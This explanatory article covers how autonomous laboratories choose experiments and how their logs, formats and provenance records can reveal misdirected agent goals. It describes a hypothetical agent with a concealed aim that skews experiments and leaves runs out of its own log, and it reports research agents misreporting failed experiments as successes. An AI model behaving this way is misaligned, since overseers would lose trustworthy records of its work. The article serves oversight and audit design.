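# Monitoring the experiment logs of autonomous laboratories for signs of misdirected goals

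## How an autonomous laboratory chooses its experiments

In an autonomous laboratory, also called a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, machines run them, and the software uses the results to choose the next ones. Researchers use these laboratories to look for better catalysts, battery materials, drugs and reaction conditions, where there are usually far more combinations than anyone could test. People set the goal of the search, but the software may then make dozens or even thousands of decisions without anyone approving each one, and some of those decisions could serve a different goal. The experiment log is an obvious place to look for signs of this, and it is easier to interpret with some knowledge of how the software makes its decisions.

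The agent is the software that chooses the experiments. It works in campaigns, each of which is a series of experiments run towards one stated objective within a budget of time, material or measurements. The assigned objective is the aim that the responsible people gave the agent for the campaign.

A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that runs experiments for remote users who specify them in software. It need not be autonomous. *Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology* draws the line at the design of the experiment: a cloud laboratory carries out a human's instructions, while an autonomous one also works out what to do. Canty, Bennett and colleagues, in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs*, draw it in much the same place. The remote user can also be an agent, however, and then the cloud laboratory becomes the hands of an autonomous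 one. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tried this arrangement in 2026, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*

### From Adam to language-model agents

In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) writes that an AI system first directly controlled laboratory equipment in 1990. The best-known early system is Adam, which King helped build and calls the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own.

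Adam worked on baker's yeast. Biologists knew that yeast contains certain enzymes but did not know which genes encode them. Adam combined a logical model of yeast metabolism with genetic databases to propose candidate genes, then grew yeast to test the proposals. It could start about 1,000 new experiments a day, according to *Representation of research hypotheses*. *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* describes Adam's explicit rule for choosing experiments, which was to minimise the total cost of identifying all the genes, and adds that people were needed only for maintenance and supplies. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* reports that Adam's builders announced its discoveries in 2009 and that manual experiments later confirmed them. A successor, Eve, followed in 2015 and searched for drugs, using statistics to decide which compounds to test instead of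 screening every one.

Most later laboratories resemble Eve more than Adam, in that they search a space of options for the best one rather than test explicit hypotheses. Language models arrived in 2023 with Coscientist, which used GPT-4 to search documentation, write code and run chemistry equipment. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which skill at answering questions about a field did not reliably carry over into competence in the laboratory. Still, by 2026 language-model agents were choosing measurements on real instruments, including one at the University of Toronto, described below.

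### One turn of the loop

The cycle has the same structure whatever the agent is. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it in a notation that is useful for what follows.

At step t the agent has a history, h_t, which consists of all earlier choices and what came of them:

h_t = (a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, …, a_(t−1), o_(t−1))

The agent uses this history to choose the next experiment, a_t. The machines run it and return an observation, o_t. The agent adds both to the history, so h_(t+1) = (h_t, a_t, o_t), and the cycle repeats.

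Suppose the campaign is a search for a liquid mixture with some property. Then a_t is a recipe, and o_t is the measured property and anything else the equipment reports, such as an image, the conditions of the run or an error message. The agent has to pick from a feasible set, A(h_t), which leaves out recipes that won't dissolve, are too viscous for the pipettes or break a safety rule. The set depends on the history partly because supplies run out.

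Real laboratories complicate this in ways that matter to anyone reading the log. Many run experiments in batches, so several choices are based on the same history. In others, a single choice is a whole protocol of mixing, heating and waiting, whose result is visible only at the end. Instruments also drift and reagents age, so the same recipe can give one result in the first week and another in the third.

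A log can record the full sequence of choices and observations, but the rule that turns h_t into a_t is part of the agent. This rule differs greatly between the two main kinds of agent.

### Optimisation algorithms

Bayesian optimisation is the most widely adopted method, according to *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026). The software fits a statistical model, called the surrogate model, to the results so far. This model predicts the result of any experiment not yet run and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. An acquisition function combines the prediction and the uncertainty into a score, and the laboratory next runs the experiment with the highest score.

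One common acquisition function simply adds the two:

score = m + w × s

Here m is the predicted result, s is the uncertainty (as a standard deviation) and w is a weight that somebody sets. An invented example shows how much the choice of experiment depends on w. Three candidate reactions are available, and the aim is the highest percentage yield.

| Candidate | Predicted yield (m) | Uncertainty (s) | Score, w = 0 | Score, w = 1 | Score, w = 2 |
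|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 2 | **60** | 62 | 64 |
| B | 55 | 8 | 55 | **63** | 71 |
| C | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 | **80** |

With no weight on uncertainty the optimiser picks A, which is much like something it has already tried. With w = 1 it picks B. With w = 2 it picks C, the candidate with the worst prediction, because the model knows so little about C that the true yield could be very high. (The switches come at w of about 0.83 and at 1.25.)

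Suppose the laboratory runs C and measures 45%. When the software refits the surrogate, C's prediction moves to about 45 and its uncertainty falls to, say, 3, which gives it a score of 51 at w = 2. If the predictions for the other two haven't changed, B is next with 71. The optimiser's objective is still the same, but the experiment has shown that C was not worth pursuing.

A choice that looks perverse, like running the reaction with the lowest predicted yield, can be what the assigned objective calls for. A reviewer can check this by recomputing the scores from the history, the surrogate model and w. With only the list of experiments, the reviewer can't tell a high w from a different objective, at least not from one choice.

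Practical acquisition functions often contain more terms. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a general form, in which the next experiment is the one that maximises

expected utility + η × information gained − λ × cost − κ × risk

Each Greek letter is a weight. An optimiser may keep avoiding one region of the search space because it predicts poor results there, because the reagents are expensive or because of a hazard penalty, and its choices alone may not show which reason applies.

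### Language-model agents

A language-model agent has no formula for choosing experiments. It is a language model that can use tools, which are ordinary programs it runs with text commands and whose output it reads. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a Toronto agent in detail. The agent decides which small wells on a plate of finished reactions to send to an instrument that separates and identifies the chemicals inside. Its tools contain no hand-coded rule for picking the next well.

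A cycle starts when a background program detects that a measurement has finished and sends the agent a short message. The agent reads the saved record of the campaign, which contains the objective, the results for each well, any quality warnings and the remaining budget. It calls tools that load the new data file and extract the signals. It then interprets the signals, which takes some judgement because a peak may come from the product or an impurity. It records the result with notes, then picks another well, asks to repeat a doubtful measurement or ends the campaign. Separate software checks every request before the instrument moves.

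The agent's log is easier to read than an optimiser's because it gives reasons in plain language, but it is harder to check because those reasons are output from the same model and nobody can recompute the choice from them. There is some evidence that the stated reasons can differ from what determined the choice. *La Agente Óptima* (Müller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Gupta and colleagues replaced the measured outcomes with randomly shuffled ones and found that the agent performed about as well as before. Its choices seem to have come mostly from what the model had learned in training, not from the experimental data. Such an agent could write a sensible note about the latest result even if that result had no effect on its next choice.

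In Óptima, a hybrid system built by Müller and colleagues, a language model sets up a Bayesian optimiser and a program runs the routine loop. The language model intervenes when something breaks or the plan needs to change, and sometimes proposes an experiment directly. The log therefore contains some experiments chosen by the optimiser and others chosen by the language model, and a reader has to know which chose each one.

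### Who sets the objective, and where people step in

People set the assigned objective, but often in words that an optimiser can't use. Canty and colleagues give the example "optimize for sustainability", which has to be translated into things the laboratory can measure soon, such as toxicity scores or waste. A language model may now do this translation. In one of Óptima's campaigns, on a robotic platform that runs reactions in a flowing stream, the operator asked for greener conditions as well as a high yield. The agent wrote its own "green score" based on catalyst loading, reagent amounts and light dose. The optimiser was therefore maximising a score that no person had written, though Müller and colleagues report that it closely matched scores that operators had designed by hand for earlier campaigns.

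After that, people tend to intervene at a few fixed points and whenever something goes wrong. In the Toronto system, an expert approves the objective, measurement method, budget and list of permitted wells once, before the campaign, and separately switches on the agent's permission to act. The agent then needs no approval for individual measurements, but the expert can revoke its permission or stop it at any time. On the flow-chemistry platform, a technician must certify that the right vials are in the right places before any reaction starts. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, robots make and test new materials overnight. If a rack jams, work halts and the system alerts a graduate student, who can log in remotely and try to fix it, according to Scientific American. Any of these interventions can alter the system's later choices.

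### Misdirected goals and the events that resemble them

A misdirected goal is any aim reflected in the agent's choices that differs from what its users want. It can arise in three ways, which require different remedies.

The simplest problem is a badly specified objective, where the agent pursues a score that is wrong. Müller and colleagues describe a clear case from a platform that mixes liquids and photographs the droplets. The operator wanted a mixture of ethanol and detergent whose droplets met a surface at an angle of 65°. The campaign script, which a language model had written, recorded every failed run as 180°, about as far from the target as an angle can be. One early suggestion contained more ethanol than the platform could deliver, so the script recorded it as 180°. The next eight suggestions all stayed below 20% ethanol. Later, two measurements failed at 30–36% ethanol, close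 to the best results so far, and the script made that region look poor too by recording them as 180°. Anyone who inferred the objective from these choices would have concluded that it penalised ethanol, and in effect it did. The agent eventually found the problem while reviewing the results and, with the operator's approval, started a clean campaign that treated failures as missing data.

A measurement can mislead in the same way. 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, describes a screening experiment in Google's robotic laboratory in which the system seemed to have found better molecules. Control experiments then showed that the molecules did not really recognise their target. The system changed its design rules, and the next round went better.

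Objective drift occurs when an agent's choices start to serve a different aim during a campaign, without an instruction to change. Suppose an agent has 40 measurements in which to find the conditions that give the most dye. Several early measurements fail, and it writes a note that clean data are important. On later turns it reads the note, repeats wells that gave clean signals and skips untested ones that might hold more dye. By measurement 30 it is choosing experiments for data quality, which nobody asked it to do. An optimiser with a fixed acquisition function is unlikely to drift this way, because its objective changes only when somebody edits the code. A language model works out its priorities again on each turn, partly from its own notes, so a small shift could reinforce itself.

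A concealed aim is one that the agent pursues while presenting its choices as serving the assigned objective. This example is hypothetical too. An agent has the job of ranking six catalysts, but it is really trying to get one of them to the top. It gives the other five fewer repeats and less favourable temperatures, and each time it writes that the experiment fills a gap in the design. Every one of those notes might be true. (A customer of a cloud laboratory can hide a purpose as well, but there the aim belongs to a person.)

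Ordinary events in a laboratory, such as instrument failures, produce the same kinds of pattern, which is a problem for a monitor. The two measurements at 30–36% ethanol failed because a backlight had shifted slightly and the software could no longer find the edge of the droplet. In Arai (2026), *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins*, language-model agents measuring quantum spins in diamond changed their choices abruptly for a good reason. They detected from repeated reference measurements that the signal was drifting, so they treated a result that agreed with their own prediction as inconclusive and revised the protocol without loosening the criteria for success.

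Software bugs can also make a sound series of choices look bizarre. A configuration mismatch disrupted one of Óptima's searches for laser materials until the agent repaired its own evaluation code. That search was purely computational, but a similar bug could occur in a laboratory. For example, a script might send a duration in minutes to a pump that takes seconds.

An approved change of plan can also look like objective drift. In the flow-chemistry campaign, after 20 valid experiments aimed at both yield and greenness, the operator told the agent to optimize yield alone. On the next valid experiment, the best yield rose from 48.5% to 58.8%, while the green score fell from 82.5 to 74.4. In a bare list of reaction conditions, the agent would look as if it had dropped one of its two aims at experiment 21 for no visible reason. A reader can tell this change from drift only if the log includes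 the operator's message.

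## What an experiment log records, and which formats exist

In the flow-chemistry campaign, the operator's message and the reaction conditions are different kinds of record, and a laboratory may well keep them in different places. The experiment log is usually several logs. The Toronto system has one database for raw files, measurements, analyses and plans, and another for conversations, the agent's tool calls and the ledger of measured wells. Liu and colleagues list as future work a single log covering sample preparation, instruments, the agent's choices and human interventions. Anyone who wants to check an agent's aim therefore has to know which log would hold the records they need, and whether those records exist.

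### Six layers

The table below divides the record into six layers and follows one invented experiment through them. It continues the earlier example, in which an optimiser searching for the highest yield, with w = 2, picked candidate C despite its low predicted yield. This version adds a candidate D, which needs a temperature of 130 °C.

| Layer | What it holds | Entry for this experiment |
|---|---|---|
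| Device events | Commands to each machine, with its readings and errors | 14:03, pump 2 dispenses 0.7 mL. 14:09, heater reads 89 °C (set to 90 °C). 14:39, heater off. |
| Workflow steps | The order of operations and whether each one finished | Fill vial 12, heat, cool, take a sample, measure. Sampling failed once, then worked. |
| Experiment specification | The experiment that the agent or a person asked for | Candidate C: 2% catalyst, 90 °C, 30 minutes. Measure the yield. |
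| Measured data | Raw files, results and quality warnings | Instrument file for vial 12. Yield 45%. No warnings. |
| Decision record | What the agent chose, from which options, on what evidence and why | Objective: highest yield. Evidence: reactions 1 to 11. Scores: A 64, B 71, C 80, D 83. First choice D, then C. |
| Authorisation record | What people approved, and what the software accepted or refused | Monday, a chemist approves the objective, 40 reactions and a limit of 110 °C. 14:01, software refuses D. 14:02, software accepts C. |

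A reader with only the first four layers would see a reaction that gave 45%, run when a way to get about 60% was already known. The decision record gives the reason for running it, and the authorisation record explains why the optimiser's first choice never appears in the data.

Even a log with every layer can miss what physically happened. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, distinguish the conditions the software commanded, those the sample experienced and those the instruments observed. In the invented experiment, the command was 90 °C and the heater's sensor read 89 °C, but the liquid in the vial might have been at 84 °C, and no layer contains that number. If the yield is poor, either the agent picked a bad experiment or the machines ran a good one badly. Xu and colleagues point out that a single performance score falls in both cases, so it can't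 show which part needs repair.

Some facts never reach the software. The system in *Autonomous Quantum Measurement with Agentic AI* (2026) monitors conditions such as temperature and the state of its electrical source during a run, but it doesn't infer the physical wiring, how the sample is mounted or the true current through the sample. Ferreira da Silva, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping the Future of Self-Driving Autonomous Laboratories Workshop*, report that participants wanted laboratories to record the environment, the condition of the equipment and what operators did, because unforeseen variables had noticeably influenced their results.

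*Beyond FAIR Data* (Kalinin, Slautin and colleagues, 2026) describes how another group searched the records of 8,470 robotic crystallisation experiments and found that humidity affected the outcome. The group then ran 1,296 further experiments to test an explanation involving traces of water. An agent that kept adjusting its recipes for humidity could look erratic to anyone reading a log that didn't record it.

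### The fields that monitoring needs

To judge whether a choice fits the assigned objective, a monitor has to estimate how probable that choice would be if the agent were pursuing the objective:

P(choice | objective, options, evidence, agent)

The log has to supply the choice and everything to the right of the bar. Three more fields help to interpret the estimate, which makes eight in all:

- the objective in force, with its budget and limits
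- the options considered
- the evidence available at that moment
- the choice
- the stated reason
- rejected proposals
- the model version and prompt (for an optimiser, the fitted surrogate model and its settings)
- human interventions

The log should record the objective that applied when the agent made the choice, which may differ from the one at the start of the campaign. It should also record the budget, which can change how an agent searches. Liu and colleagues ran their agent on archived measurements from 28 wells and varied how many it could request. Under tight limits, it typically reached the best well at about the seventh measurement. When it had enough budget for all 28, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best well at the 21st. That was a single run, so the difference may not be typical, but someone who didn't know the budget could easily have concluded that the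 agent had stopped looking for the best well.

The options matter because optimisers with different values of w can make the same choice when their options differ. Suppose the laboratory had run out of the reagent for C and D was forbidden. An optimiser with w = 2 would then pick B. An optimiser with w = 1 would also pick B when A, B and C were all available. Unless the log lists the options, a reader can't tell these cases apart.

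The log needs a snapshot of the data the optimiser had when it chose each experiment. Suppose a chemist discovers the next day that the instrument read too low for one of the eleven earlier reactions, and corrects the value in the database. A reviewer who recomputes the scores from the corrected table could find a different top-scoring experiment and wrongly conclude that the optimiser had not followed its own rule. The correction should be a new entry that leaves the old value in place.

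What counts as "the agent" depends on its type. For a language model, it includes the model version and the prompt, since changing either could change the agent's choices. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026), a review of computing rather than laboratories, notes that surrogate models and other numerical methods may have no prompt or conversation to save. Their decisions can instead depend on the model's saved state, how the data were prepared, the uncertainty estimates and the rule that turns a prediction into an action.

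An agent's stated reasons are worth logging even though they may not be its real ones. If the agent writes that a measurement fills a gap in the experimental design, a reviewer can at least check whether there was a gap.

Rejected proposals show what the agent tried to do and couldn't, which experimental results cannot show. During the Toronto campaign, the agent made 465 tool calls in its main workspace, and the software refused or deferred 12 requests. Most were routine, such as three requests to queue a well that was already in the queue. In one case, though, the agent tried to start a measurement before the researcher had switched on its permission to act. That attempt shows no sign of a misdirected goal, and the agent responded by posting the request for the researcher to review. But an agent with a misdirected goal might repeatedly request something off limits, and a log of completed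 experiments would not record those requests.

The same campaign shows why human interventions need their own log entries. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface did not allow changes to an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign record, outside the approval process. The agent still decided the order and the repeats, but it could no longer leave any wells out. The full coverage of the plate was therefore the researcher's decision and should not be read as the agent's preference.

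Kalinin and colleagues propose a record for AI-controlled experiments that covers much of this list. They write the decision at time t as

D_t = {G_t, E_t, R_t, 𝒜_t, U_t, a_t, τ_t, override, outcome}

The formula's terms are the goal, the evidence, the reward or objective, the candidate actions, the uncertainty or utility of each, the selected action, the delay, any human override and the outcome. It has no separate term for a prompt or for a reason stated in words. The recommended trace would also include safety filtering, which would capture some of the rejected proposals, and would identify whether a person, a script, an optimiser or an agent was in control. The recommended record for people is lighter, because nobody wants to describe every manual adjustment.

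*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) approaches logging in terms of responsibility. In its experiments, several agents worked under the high-level guidance of one scientist, so it mattered who had proposed, approved, rejected or corrected each action. The researchers kept the complete messages among the agents and between the agents and the scientist. One agent may make a questionable choice and another may approve it, and a log that attributes everything to "the system" would hide which agent did what.

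### What existing records leave out

Most laboratories have nothing like this. Kalinin and colleagues tested how much of the decision process they could recover from ordinary files. They used an archive of 118,298 records made between 2023 and 2026 by an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a very fine tip.

The files were enough to reconstruct working sessions, likely changes of the tip and habitual sequences of actions. In the sessions that people seemed to be running by hand, they followed a move to a new spot with spectroscopy (a detailed measurement at a point) 90% of the time and with another image 5% of the time. A monitor would use regularities like these to build a baseline.

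In those same sessions, 18.8% of acquisitions and 31.8% of acquisition time went to retaking the same image with different settings. The operator presumably judged each previous image inadequate, but the archive doesn't record what was wrong with it. The archive also doesn't record who or what was in control, so the researchers had to guess from the timing which sessions were manual.

About 80% of the records also contained nothing to identify the material under the microscope. Work on each material tended to come in blocks of weeks or months, so a gradual change in any setting might reflect only a change of sample. A monitor with only these files could easily mistake that change for objective drift.

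Newer systems that people and agents share have some of the same gaps. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (2026) describes a seven-month audit of one such notebook. When there were several ways to fit a curve to the data, somebody had to designate one as the accepted fit. The notebook had no field for the reason, and the only record of it was unstructured text in one agent's study. This choice comes after the experiment, but it can affect the result that the agent acts on next. If the accepted fit consistently favours one catalyst, the agent's later choices of experiment may favour it too.

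Storage limits can also remove information. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes an open-source research assistant that runs on a scientist's own computer and logs each tool call on one line. If the inputs to a call exceed 4 kilobytes, the log keeps only a shortened preview. That is fine for most commands, but a list of several thousand candidate experiments would not fit, and the options an agent could choose from are among the fields a monitor most needs. The paper also cites a 2026 survey that found no shared scheme for recording an agent's run.

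### The formats in use

Several standards cover parts of the log. SiLA 2 and OPC UA LADS, which cover device events, define how software finds an instrument, sends it commands and reads its state. Neither produces a log by itself, because a program still has to save the messages. *Model Hardware Standard*, an August 2026 analysis by the technology company noze, reports that SiLA 2 dates from 2018 and that its developers had updated the software that month.

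AnIML and the Allotrope formats deal mainly with measured data. AnIML is a text format for samples, methods and results from analytical instruments, and it can hold an audit trail of changes. Allotrope is a set of data formats and shared vocabularies designed to give the same measurement the same name whichever instrument made it. It comes from a foundation that pharmaceutical companies set up.

XDL and ESCALATE are closer to the experiment specification. XDL turns a written chemical synthesis into steps that a machine can run. ESCALATE combines machine-readable experiment specifications with metadata and structured reports, and its developers built it for chemistry experiments guided by an algorithm. It therefore suits monitoring better than the instrument standards do, although it predates language-model agents.

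W3C PROV is a general way of describing where something came from. It uses relations to connect entities (such as data), activities (processes) and agents (the people or software responsible for them). In the invented experiment, the 45% yield is an entity, the measurement that generated it is an activity and the optimiser is an agent. Anyone can extend PROV with more specific terms, and many workflow systems have their own extensions.

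*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C PROV standard to AI agents. It records each use of a tool as an activity and links that activity to the model call that informed it. The call is linked to the prompt, the response and a description of the model, including its name, provider and settings. The same graph holds prompts and ordinary scientific data, so a user can trace a decision back to the first sensor reading, or forward to everything it affected.

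Their example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. After each layer, a physics model predicts the consequences of several possible settings for the next layer, and a program scores them. A language model then picks one, using its earlier decisions and guidance from the user. One example query retrieves the agent's decision at layer 2, the scored options it had and the reasoning it gave. The answer would cover three of the eight fields (the choice, the options and the stated reason) and part of a fourth, the evidence. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development, so Souza and colleagues ran the queries on a workflow that imitated the real one. Their first implementation recorded only a name and identifier for the agent, though the format allows more, such as software versions.

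The table compares all eight formats against the list of fields. The last column is based only on what a format explicitly provides for, since a laboratory can put almost anything into a free-text note.

| Format | What it records | Users and status | Missing fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLA 2 | Instrument commands, settings and responses | Instrument makers and laboratory-software developers; dates from 2018, under active maintenance | All except the choice, which appears only as commands |
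| OPC UA LADS | Device functions, states, programs and results | Makers of laboratory equipment; part of the OPC UA family of industrial standards | All except the choice and some of the evidence |
| AnIML | Samples, methods, results and changes to the file | Analytical laboratories; a long-running project under the standards body ASTM | Objective, options, reason, rejected proposals, model and prompt |
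| Allotrope | Measurements and their context, in a shared vocabulary | Mainly pharmaceutical companies and their suppliers | Objective, options, reason, rejected proposals, model and prompt |
| XDL | Materials, equipment and steps of a synthesis | Groups working on robotic chemistry; published in 2020, with later extensions | All except the choice |
| ESCALATE | Experiment specifications, metadata and reports | Groups doing algorithm-guided chemistry; published in 2019 | A language model's prompt and stated reason |
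| W3C PROV | Data, processes, responsible parties and the relations among them | Many scientific workflow systems; a web standard since 2013 | No specific terms for most of the list, but users can add them |
| PROV-AGENT | Prompts, responses, model settings, tool use and the data involved | Oak Ridge and users of its open-source Flowcept software; published in 2025 | No specific terms for the objective in force, rejected proposals or approvals |

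A laboratory would have to combine several of these formats. It might save SiLA 2 messages for the devices, AnIML files for the measurements and PROV-AGENT records for the decisions, with a shared identifier for each experiment. It would still need its own terms for the current objective and for refusals, and without a common definition, other laboratories would probably choose different terms.

### Experiments written as code

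Another approach starts from the specification. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiment-as-Code Labs*, propose that an agent should describe the experiment it wants in a short, standard text and leave the details to other software. In their example, the raw command to a pump is a string of bytes that means nothing to most readers. The equivalent in their system is

pump_2.dispense: {flow_rate: 4, volume: 0.7}

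A program called a compiler checks the description, works out which steps depend on which, and adds what the agent left out, such as safety checks and shutdown steps. A scheduler assigns the work to machines. While the experiment runs, the software compares each step with a central record of the laboratory, including which devices are free and whether their calibration is still valid. Yang and colleagues tried the approach on a real measurement of ionic conductivity in a battery laboratory at the University of Michigan.

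For monitoring, the main benefit is that the specification separates what the agent asked for from what the compiler added. The two look the same in a log of device events. For example, the compiler inserts a rinse after every run, so a reviewer who saw only the device events might wonder why the agent kept rinsing a tube.

It also reveals choices that nobody made deliberately. One incubator manufacturer recommends waiting at least two hours after the display reaches the target temperature, so the 24 hours in "Incubate for 24 hours" could start before or after that wait. A plate washer may take its needle height from a default for that type of plate. If the log showed the height but not where it came from, a factory setting would look like the agent's decision.

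In PhysKit, the system in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026), the user and the agent agree on a permitted range for every setting before a campaign. A fixed program then rejects any proposal that goes outside a range or omits a required setting, and it never fills in a default. Each request and its result stay on disk. Every required setting in an accepted proposal was therefore stated by the agent, though the agent may not have given it much thought.

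These formats don't record why an experiment was chosen. An experiment-as-code file for candidate C contains the catalyst, temperature and time, but not that A, B and D were also possible, so a record of the decision has to come from another source.

### The Model Hardware Standard

On 27 August 2026 Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a specification that lets AI agents operate any device with a programmable interface. The standard began as a collaboration with HHMI Janelia, a biomedical research campus.

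The core of MHS is a driver, software that translates between a computer and a device. The driver offers simple read and write commands, which might get or set a temperature. Users can also add descriptions in ordinary language for facts that aren't apparent from the code, like the weight of a robot arm. The driver then generates a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. An agent can send commands through the Model Context Protocol (a common way of connecting language models to tools), a command line or code files.

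The driver enforces the limits, so they don't depend on the agent's good behaviour. According to noze, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University induced six faults, including a missing plate and an active emergency stop, and the system blocked all six before any device moved. The test was small, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* adds that a common driver can't work out accurate limits by itself or guarantee that the descriptions are complete. If the owner of a heater forgets to enter its maximum temperature, a dangerous request may go through without leaving a refusal for a monitor to find.

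If laboratories saved every read and write, MHS could usefully give them device events in a common form across many instruments. It wouldn't give them the objective, the options or the reason. Anthropic's announcement describes no decision record. As of 29 August, noze had found no official repository, and the specification was not public. Anthropic plans to make it open source after the preview, and could still add a decision record. That record would also need room for what people tell the agent. For example, Genentech's researchers had to explain that foam, not a software bug, was causing errors.

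A log can also leave out choices that are written into code. In one test, Anthropic's model Claude repeatedly adjusted a laser and looked at the beam through a camera to learn how the adjustments worked. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser in a single command, without any reasoning along the way. A log of the first phase would contain many separate choices, while each later alignment would appear as one line. The choices behind that line are in the script, so a reviewer needs the exact version that ran.

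### Linking actions to reasons

A log can record all eight fields without showing how they connect. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue that current provenance logs don't explicitly link what an agent did to the reasoning behind it. They are writing about research agents that search the literature, run code and write reports, not agents in physical laboratories. They say the logs of such agents can contain every search and program and still leave out how the evidence led to the conclusion. Running the agent again doesn't solve this, because a language model may make different choices the second time.

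One of their cases is close to a misdirected goal. The AI Scientist, a system that carries out machine-learning research, was asked to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network while keeping it accurate. In its experiments, both accuracy and computation increased. The resulting manuscript still presented this as better training efficiency, with accuracy as the main evidence. Rasheed and colleagues argue that catching such a switch requires a record linking the objective to the measure of success, and that measure to the decision to accept the result. Without this record, an automated reviewer can find the manuscript consistent with its own data.

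Their criticism is based on published failures, not a measurement of how often logs lack these links. In autonomous laboratories, it applies much more strongly to language-model agents than to optimisers. An optimiser calculates its choice from the evidence, so a log that contains the data, the surrogate model and the value of w also contains the reasoning. For language-model agents, PROV-AGENT attaches a prompt and a response to each use of a tool, which is a clear improvement on a separate chat log. But this can establish only that the evidence was in the prompt, not that it affected the choice, so the graph would have looked normal even for the agent that performed about as well with shuffled results.

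*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance for language-model agents in general, identifies another limit of PROV: it handles relations such as "use" and "generate" but has no direct way to express "support" or "contradict". In the invented experiment, PROV can record that the optimiser used the 45% result when it chose its next reaction, but it has no standard term for the fact that the result counted against C. A person or program has to compare the content of the evidence with the claim, and that comparison can be wrong.

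Rasheed and colleagues propose a standard for measuring how much of a report has recorded evidence behind it, whether the links to that evidence are sound, whether contradictions are visible and how much effort an audit takes. A laboratory could apply similar measures to experiment choices, for example by asking a chemist to trace 20 choices back to the results that prompted them and timing how long it takes.

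The links also have to match what happened. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, points out that experiment-tracking software can confirm that someone could repeat a run with the recorded settings. It doesn't confirm that the agent reported those settings in its write-up, and a provenance graph doesn't by itself guarantee that the recorded steps were the ones that ran.

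## Keeping the log complete, unaltered and checkable

A log can contain all eight fields and still be useless for monitoring if the agent wrote it. The monitor would then compare the assigned objective with the agent's own account of its choices, and an agent with a concealed aim could make the two match. The agent that secretly favours one of six catalysts could do this without recording anything false, by leaving out the runs in which another catalyst did well.

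Gaps in a log can hide problems even when nobody intends to deceive. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes an AI tool that rated the risk of manufacturing problems for a drug company. Staff approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. They noticed that one site never received a "high" only when they compared a few months of ratings. That site did packaging, but the tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, and it gave low ratings when words such as "sterile" were missing. If half the ratings had been missing, the pattern would have been much harder to see.

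### Who writes the log

Some research agents keep their own records. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have language models take a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. At the end of each session, the coding agent had to record the work it had completed, its decisions with reasons, and the files it had changed. Its prompt included a rule against deleting or summarising earlier entries, but that rule worked only if the agent obeyed it.

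The notes helped the agent keep track of a long project but were less useful as evidence. The models repeatedly reported success when an experiment had clearly failed, and Trehan and Chopra traced this to an evaluation step that relied on the agent's report files instead of the raw logs. They didn't measure how often this happened, and four projects is a small sample.

The laboratory's own services can write the log instead. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) presents VERID, Google's software layer between an agent and a set of laboratory robots. The agent sends requests to a server, which first tries each block of commands on a simulated copy of the equipment. If the block passes, the robots run it. VERID saves the state of its model before, during and after the block, along with video, instrument readings and a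 log that links each line of the protocol to the hardware commands it produced.

To hide a dispensing step from VERID, an agent would have to get the robot to do it without going through the server. But Delley and colleagues built the system to help agents find errors in their experiments, and their three case studies don't include an agent that tries to tamper with the record.

The server can't supply the agent's reasons, so a laboratory needs the agent's notes as well. It makes sense for the server to save the stated reason with the request, before any machine moves, so the agent can't adjust the reason to suit the result. The server should record people's changes too, including any made outside the normal approval step, like the budget change in Toronto.

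### Five requirements for an auditable record

*Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (Wong, 2026) proposes five requirements for experiments run by AI agents. It covers only machine learning, but the requirements can be adapted to laboratories fairly easily. The last column gives possible laboratory equivalents.

| Requirement | Meaning in Wong's study | In a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
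| Bounded edits | The agent can't change protected data or evaluation files | The agent can change a recipe but not the formula for the yield |
| Complete accounting of attempts | The log includes invalid proposals and crashes | Refused recipes and failed runs get entries |
| Independent adjudication | Fixed rules outside the agent accept or reject each result | A separate program decides whether a measurement is valid |
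| Provenance links | Each attempt links to the change, settings, run, score and decision | Each yield links to a request, a vial and a raw file |
| Recomputability | Anyone can recompute the summary figures from the log | A reviewer can check the failure rate without repeating a reaction |

The droplet campaign described earlier fell short on adjudication, because a language model had written the script that scored its failed runs.

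In Wong's system, a language model proposes one change to a program, such as a different learning rate. Separate software, called the control plane, checks that the change affects only permitted files. It then creates a marker file, starts the run, reads the score and keeps the change only if the score has improved. Finally, it adds one record to the log and deletes the marker. If the computer crashes partway through, the marker remains, and the next campaign can't begin until the log contains a record of the failure.

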